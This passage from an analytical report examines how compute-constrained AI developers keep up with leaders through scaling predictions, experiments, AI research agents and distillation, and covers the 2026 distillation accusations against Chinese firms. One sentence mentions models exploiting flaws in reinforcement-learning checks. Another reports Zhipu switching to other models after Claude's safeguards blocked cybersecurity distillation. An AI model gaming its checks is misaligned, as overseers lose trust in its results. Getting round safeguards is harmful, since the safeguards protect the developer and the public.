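4. They train a medium-sized model to check the prediction before they start the expensive run.

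Researchers also need hyperparameter transfer, which means using the best settings for small models to choose those for larger ones. Suppose the best learning rate is 0.008 for a model with 1 million parameters, 0.004 for one with 4 million and 0.002 for one with 16 million. It halves each time the model quadruples in size, so a researcher would try 0.001 for a model with 64 million. Gundlach and colleagues similarly tuned learning rates for models of several sizes and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

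Small errors can make these predictions badly wrong. Suppose that in the invented example the new method's measured result is one percentage point too good in the smallest test and one point too bad in the largest. The trend then puts the crossover near 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twenty times too high. A laboratory planning a run of 10²¹ FLOP would wrongly keep the old method.

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws, which the Chinchilla work later corrected, are a case of failed extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the error to three causes: Kaplan's team used small models, did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and used the same warm-up period (when the learning rate rises at the start of training) for models of every size. The mistake had little effect at small sizes, so the team's experiments were unlikely to reveal it.

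Bad settings can also make a whole method look worse than it is. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent and a batch size above 128. A 2025 study found that, with the right settings, the gap between this optimiser and Adam was very small for transformers, although researchers had long thought stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse.

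Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than pretraining. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the theory of reinforcement learning is less mature, so the team had to run several experiments to find good hyperparameters for each base model. Some problems appear only in very large runs, as DeepSeek found when V4's training became unstable.

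Checking predictions can take more compute than making them. *LinMix* trained about 7,200 small models, with 30 to 100 million parameters, in a total of 6,600 GPU-hours. Its 44 larger models, with 1 or 4 billion parameters, took about 25,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory with only enough compute for the small models would have had to rely on its predictions without checking them.

Some benefits can be worked out without a large experiment. Anyone can count the numbers that DeepSeek's latent attention stores per token and calculate how much memory it saves. Researchers need training runs only to check that the model's quality doesn't drop.

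### How much compute goes into experiments

Companies use far more compute to develop a model than to train the final version, so they evidently don't rely on small tests alone. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went into final training runs.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
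| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's spending followed a similar pattern, V3's $5.6 million final training run would imply R&D compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute excluding final runs, more than twelve times what the two Chinese companies together spent on all R&D compute, including final runs.

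These shares are rough. The spending figures for MiniMax and Zhipu come from their stock market filings, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate for all three companies. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. The OpenAI total also depends on a guess about how the company spread research costs over several years.

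The rest of the money paid for synthetic training data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

A developer that follows the leaders should be able to skip many experiments by copying methods that others have already tested. It should then spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of its Hailuo video models, and would be about 12% without them.

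The best measurements come from Olmo 3. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 8.34 million H100-hours for the whole family, with 82.2% used for development and 17.8% for final runs. At $2 an hour, the total is $16.7 million. The Olmo 3 technical report gives a cost of $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at the same hourly price but without most of this development work.

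Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. In an earlier study of models with much less post-training, Morrison and colleagues found that development took about half of the total. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each has its own settings and data to test. A post-training recipe whose final run takes little compute may therefore still have taken a lot of compute to find.

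### Can researchers replace experiment compute?

A laboratory with few chips could hire more researchers and have them design each experiment more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They combined research compute K and researchers L into research effort F:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

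γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits progress however many people the laboratory hires. The table shows what happens to a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's research compute if both inputs have equal weight.

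| Elasticity σ | Research effort with as many researchers as the rival | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

If the elasticity is 2.58, a Chinese laboratory could do well by hiring more people. DeepSeek's early-career salaries are about half those at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a team 2.5 times the size of a rival's would cost only about a quarter more. Low wages would hardly matter if the elasticity were near zero.

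Whitfill and Wu got both results from the same data, which covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies used much more compute per researcher. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

But the models also grew, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

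E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the full run is as informative as the full run, x is 1,000. In this version the estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so adding researchers without adding experiments is almost useless.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption is most harmful to the second version, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, leaving almost no variation from which to estimate its effect. The increase in Olmo's development share suggests that the real ratio changes.

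The formula for E shows why skill at extrapolation matters. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's research compute can run as many useful experiments if it can learn the same things from experiments a tenth as large. It loses this advantage when a method's effects at large scale can't be predicted from small runs.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of its model.

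### AI research agents

AI agents could weaken the limit on experiments by choosing them better, because each bad experiment they avoid saves compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison from April 2026 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

However, agents need compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of chips has to divide them between agents and experiments, whereas it could hire human researchers without using any chips. As Epoch AI points out, leading companies can run more of the best models to speed up their research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

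How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns from agents diminish. In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared agents and human programmers on speeding up nanoGPT training. Human work cost about $2,500 per 1% improvement. The agent found its first improvements more cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on the model and experiments.

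If agents generally stopped finding improvements at that point, a small laboratory could run enough of them to get almost all the help they can give, and the leaders would gain little by running more. But METR's curve comes from a single run on one small model, and newer agents may keep finding improvements for longer. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that it, at least, expects to gain from running agents on a much larger scale.

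## Copying and distillation from leading developers

A developer that lets others run the compute-intensive experiments can use more of its own compute for training. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether such shortcuts could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. It considered three routes: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leaders, and only the first could put the follower ahead.

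### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers invent faster, partly because the transformer, reasoning models and scaling laws for language models all came from Google or OpenAI.

The original transformer experiments used so little compute that Google may have succeeded more because of its researchers than its chips. But smaller developers can't easily hire better researchers either. For example, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

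### Copying the leaders' methods

Papers and open models spread methods most directly, but secrets also leak. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that a valuable training secret may fit into a few sentences, or even one, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also mentions that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole information about how the company develops its technology.

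Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps other developers achieve it. When Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of protein shapes, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

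Reasoning models followed the same pattern. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The true delay was probably longer, because OpenAI must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, before o1 came out, so R1 wasn't purely a copy.

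However, copying also helps rich developers. An Epoch AI analyst heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. If that is true, Anthropic, which has plenty of compute, copied the method much faster than DeepSeek did. The leading developers also read DeepSeek's papers and hire researchers from universities and smaller companies.

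A follower that copies a leader's methods might still need three months to work out which details matter and train a new model. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the latest methods are only about 1.3 times as efficient as those from three months earlier. Copying can therefore keep a follower's methods nearly up to date, but the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's compute.

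### How distillation works

Distillation transfers what a model has learned instead of the method for training it. The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one the student. A developer who can use the teacher only through an interface, by sending it prompts and receiving text, proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Collect prompts that cover the skills the student should learn.
2. Send them to the teacher and store its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
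3. Discard bad answers, for example by running a program that checks the results.
4. Fine-tune the student to predict the stored answers token by token.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

Lambert, who worked on the Olmo 3 models, writes in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that the first step is often the hardest, and that answers without the teacher's reasoning are very hard to train on.

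Google researchers introduced a more informative version of distillation in 2015. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability q(v), and the student gives it a probability p(v). Training minimises

−Σ q(v)·log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens. An interface usually returns only the token the teacher chose, v*, so the student's developer has to minimise −log p(v*) instead. Suppose the teacher gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%. The original method teaches the student both numbers at once, while a single answer from an interface shows only one of the words. Averaged over many answers the two methods agree, so the interface version needs more text to convey the same information.

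Distillation needs far less text than pretraining. DeepSeek fine-tuned the models it distilled from R1 on about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's count. At two operations per active parameter per token, a model of R1's size could generate that many tokens with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of V3's pretraining compute.

The teacher model's owner supplies the compute that generates the answers, which makes distillation especially useful to a company with money but too few chips. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) calls it a "shortcut to more compute". A developer can buy answers as it needs them instead of financing a large cluster. The teacher can also clean existing data, write practice tasks and grade other models' answers.

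### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models show how much of R1's performance students of different sizes could reach.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
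| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the smallest student model scored 86% as high as its teacher. On GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options gives 25%, its lead over chance was only about a fifth of the teacher's. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between tests, it is a poor guide to general ability.

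Broader comparisons suggest a smaller gain. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. At equal parameter counts, that means a sixth of the pretraining compute under the 6ND rule. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of 6 as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. The factor also excludes the teachers' compute. According to Interconnects, the project used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data.

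OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and they probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of stored knowledge.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. If distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of three, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform as if it had almost a third.

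Leading companies distil their own models too, mainly to make cheaper versions for customers. Google's Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models. But only a follower can buy answers from a model much better than its own, which makes distillation the one route of the three that clearly favours the poorer developer.

The gain from distillation probably depends on scale, though differently from the transformer's gain. A student model far too small for the task can't reproduce the teacher's abilities, and one that already performs nearly as well as the teacher has little room to improve by imitating it. The gain should therefore be largest between these extremes, but no published experiment has measured how it varies with scale. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it across a broad range of tasks.

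The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that Olmo and OpenThoughts, another open project, had great difficulty updating their recipes to use the strongest models, and that a smaller model often worked better. A developer therefore needs to run experiments to find out which outputs help, as with any other training data.

### Does data explain why followers stay close?

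AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives distillation a larger role. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers produced or bought more and better data, including enormous numbers of worked examples from human experts. Followers can extract such data from a public interface, but not the leaders' hyperparameters, training tricks and small changes to model design. If those drove progress, Patel reasons, open models would have more trouble staying within about four months of the best closed ones.

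The short lag alone doesn't support the conclusion. Training techniques also spread through papers and people, as happened with reasoning models. Compute growth could also explain the lag, since a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leaders' can stay a constant distance behind. Epoch AI guesses that the capability gap has been stable because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much.

The premise that data matters a great deal has better support. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers usually call algorithmic progress. Patel's site later published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the September 2026 experiment in which newer data brought larger gains than newer model recipes.

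But that experiment compared public text collections, which developers can get without distilling a model, and left out synthetic data and examples written by experts. It therefore doesn't test whether distillation keeps followers close to leading developers.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, disputes how much distilled data contributes. It argues that the teacher's answers mostly help a model get started on a new kind of task, and that the large gains then come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. According to the essay, the hard parts are building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from exploiting flaws in the checks, and a teacher's answers solve none of these problems. It also cites R1-Zero, which learned to reason without any such examples.

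Patel would count reinforcement learning as another way of making data, since the developer uses compute to find correct solutions and then trains the model on them. This is partly right, because once one developer has done that search with a teacher model, a student model can learn from the results. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student did better when trained on a teacher's solutions than through its own reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore get close to an existing model with less compute, but to match the next one it still needs the practice tasks and the compute to use them.

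Distilled data also has a substitute in examples produced by human experts. American developers pay companies such as Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for these examples, and the Zyphra essay argues that Chinese developers could hire Chinese experts to do the same work. On this view, they distil because it is cheaper, faster and less trouble, and it gives them nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

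### The accusations of 2026

Leading American companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations of large-scale distillation in early 2026. The most detailed, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported far larger numbers and named more companies.

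| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total given |
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu AI | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |

These counts measure how much the companies used Claude, not how much their models improved. Interconnects judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. By September, DeepSeek's total was 80 times as large, but some of those exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed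 customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work.

Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of export controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips.

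That last point applies to the whole training process but not to the distillation step. Fine-tuning a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. A chip shortage limits a developer that distills mainly because the developer needs a good base model first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) and StepFun. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes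 the cost of data obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

In April, Toner had reached a different judgement, that the scale of the effort suggests Chinese companies get at least some benefit, but public information doesn't show how much, and distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but on the public evidence, Toner's view better fits what V3 and V4 reveal about DeepSeek's own engineering. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, likewise quotes an analyst who credits the more efficient attention methods that Chinese developers found.

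None of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and none of the six companies the agencies accused responded to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the agencies' charges a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. China's Commerce Ministry called them unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures based on them, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

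In an earlier dispute, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, which was released in July. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train K3, and according to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot sent the overwhelming majority of its requests to Anthropic's less advanced Opus models. Moonshot could therefore have distilled Claude on a large scale without copying Anthropic's best model.

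The Commerce Ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that at least one American company, Thinking Machines, has used a Chinese model's outputs. It pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Moonshot had released K2.5 openly. American companies can therefore learn from Chinese models too, but a company at the frontier has less to learn from a weaker model.

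### Cutting off the teacher

Anthropic now looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, blocks the requests, bans the accounts and shares what it learns with other developers. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. Google also stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably to prevent distillation, according to Interconnects. The low-budget s1 project had depended on such reasoning traces.

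Safeguards on one model can lead distillers to switch to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model.

Stricter measures also affect honest customers. The three US agencies advised companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The surest protection is to keep a model private, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But companies earn money by selling access, and Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will soon stop offering it.

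A model distilled from a stronger one can overtake it if its developer continues training it with reinforcement learning. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (Associated Press, 2026), which would be a reasonable conclusion about a company that only imitated.

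Estimates of what Chinese developers would lose if they stopped distilling American models are mostly guesses. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have their own valuable data. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports an internal DeepSeek estimate that the company's lag behind the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months.

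That would be a further delay of three to six months. If frontier training compute grows four to five times a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, this delay is equivalent to having roughly two to four times less compute. The DeepSeek estimate is second-hand and the growth rates are rough, but the result is close to Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows the gap by a factor of several.

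## What model data show about compute and catch-up

The scores of released models are a check on such guesses because they reflect everything the developer did, including distillation and unpublished methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of the difference in their scores came from compute. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use when answering.

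### Separating compute from methods

The team took scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, calculated each model's training compute as 6ND, and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds, and β₀ is a constant. The other terms divide up the differences between models:

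- β·log₁₀(C) is the effect of training compute. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%.
- δ is the effect of the release period and represents progress that all developers share.
- ν is the effect of the developer. It covers lasting advantages such as private data or better engineering, the "secret sauce" of the title.
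- ε is whatever remains, such as an unusual training recipe or luck.

The formula 10^(effect/β) converts any of these effects into a compute-equivalent gain. For models released from July 2024 onwards, δ is 0.692 higher than in the first year of the data, which gives a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.4-fold a year. But models from October 2023 to June 2024 already show a 7.8-fold gain, so the regression finds no shared progress after that period. The data are probably too noisy to date the progress this precisely, since most of the 809 models are variants of only 211 base models.

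Compute efficiency varies more between developers than between periods. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each FLOP as small developers did, OpenAI about 10 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company, with a 41-fold difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

The figure for DeepSeek is surprisingly low but unreliable. It is statistically indistinguishable from no advantage, and it is probably too low because the data set gives DeepSeek-V3 about 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a calculation using the model's total parameters. Using its active parameters gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times less.

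### Is the frontier driven by compute?

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain the rise in the best score and the fall in the compute needed to score at least 15%. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds.

| Term | Best model: Llama 2 70B → GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 → Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
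| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The score at the frontier rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and extra compute accounts for more than 100% of that improvement. The team attributes 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep its lead without better access to compute.

This result relies on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 10^27.6 FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Under Epoch AI's most generous hardware assumptions, with the hardware running at 40% of peak speed, the total is only about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a seventh as much. With the lower figure, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2, which is still most of the total, so the conclusion holds.

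As a check, the team removed all the estimates from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model, and compute still seemed to explain 1.5 of its 1.8-point advantage over Llama 2 in log-odds. But that calculation again uses V3's total parameters. With active parameters and the same β, compute explains only about 0.5 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage. The claim that compute drives the frontier therefore fits the largest American models much better than it fits DeepSeek.

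### Why small models improved so quickly

Among the ten large developers, the least compute needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

One reason is that "small" means different things in the two studies. Minitron 4B took about 10^21.4 FLOP, thousands of times as much as the largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained. They also used the same text for all their models and measured loss, while commercial developers can choose better text and fine-tune their models to answer exam questions. In the September 2026 experiment, better text helped small models more than better model recipes did.

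Distillation is another reason, and Minitron shows how much it can distort the compute count. Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training the rest to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only this last step. Nvidia had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used. If that compute counts, the 50-fold saving disappears. Epoch AI gives the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

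The third reason is that the trend follows only the most efficient model at each date. Suppose model efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. The best of 100 models would then be about four times as efficient as the best of ten, even if methods hadn't improved. As more developers release models, the efficiency record rises partly because there are more attempts.

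The two studies are therefore compatible. Model designs can improve slowly at small scale even while small models improve quickly on benchmarks because of better data and larger models trained by others. A compute-constrained developer benefits either way, but part of the saving depends on other developers' compute.

The regression also gives a weak test of whether shared progress depends on scale. Among the large developers' models, progress was worth a factor of about 1.7 in the half with less training compute and 51 in the half with more. This gap is weak evidence of scale dependence because the estimate for the smaller models is too uncertain to distinguish from zero progress. The 51 is also inflated by an unusually low β of 0.467 for the larger models, which errors in their estimated compute could have caused. When β was allowed to change over time, it rose from 0.642 to 0.802, but the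 increase was smaller than its standard error. The data start in late 2022, well after developers had switched to transformers, so they can't show the effect of that switch, the largest known scale-dependent gain.

### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

All these gains depend on β, and data on released models can give a misleading estimate of it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains the problem using Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Some developers have better methods than others at any given date, and this affects how much compute and data they decide to use, but the 2024 study assumed that all developers' methods were equally good.

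If developers with better methods also use more data, a regression attributes some of the improvement from methods to data, and so underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers use less data, the regression overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with true progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the amount of data and the unobserved quality of methods gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%.

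Some evidence suggests that the error overstates progress. Controlled experiments give a scaling exponent of about 0.37 for data, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The rate of progress is the trend over time divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the estimated rate is nine times too high. An apparent threefold improvement each year would then be an actual improvement of only 13%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data.

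Mertens and colleagues remove part of this bias by estimating a separate effect for each large developer. This accounts for lasting differences in quality, but not for a company that improves its methods and raises its compute at the same time. If the true β were 0.6 and the period effect stayed the same, the shared gain would be 14 instead of 7.5. With a β of 1, it would be 4.9. The best remedy is to run experiments that vary compute or methods independently, but at the frontier nobody outside the leading companies can afford them.

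### How far behind the followers are

A simpler way to study catch-up is to measure how long followers take to reach the leaders' old scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and finds the first date when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

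Other estimates use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cover only cybersecurity. Epoch AI compares all Chinese models with American ones on its capabilities index, which weights each benchmark by difficulty. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), measures Kimi K3 on two indexes.

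| Source | Followers | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | Same | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Zhipu | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity tests | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (range 4–14) |
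| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Open models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (estimated score) | 4.4–5.3 months |

The measured gap depends most on the choice of test. Kimi K3 did best on an index that gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese developers are strong. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that Zhipu can concentrate on a few valuable uses and leave out image processing, while OpenAI and Anthropic serve many kinds of customer. Developers can also tune their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder to train for.

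Measuring the gap in points instead of months can make it seem almost closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has nearly disappeared, and Caixin Global (2026) puts it at 2.7%. When scores are close to a test's ceiling, or many models arrive within a few months, a difference of a few per cent can still mean a substantial delay.

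The lags in the table are all backward-looking. A forward-looking lag is the time followers will need to match today's best model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3. The longer figure is a forecast, but it is more relevant to how long a new capability will remain exclusive.

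Unreleased models make the true gap larger than these figures show. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public had no comparable model until Claude Fable 5 came out in June, three and a half months later. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 would therefore look at least three months closer to Anthropic than it was. The early version of Mythos may have been weaker than the final one, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so one can't simply add three months to every lag.

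### Does a steady lag mean that algorithms replace compute?

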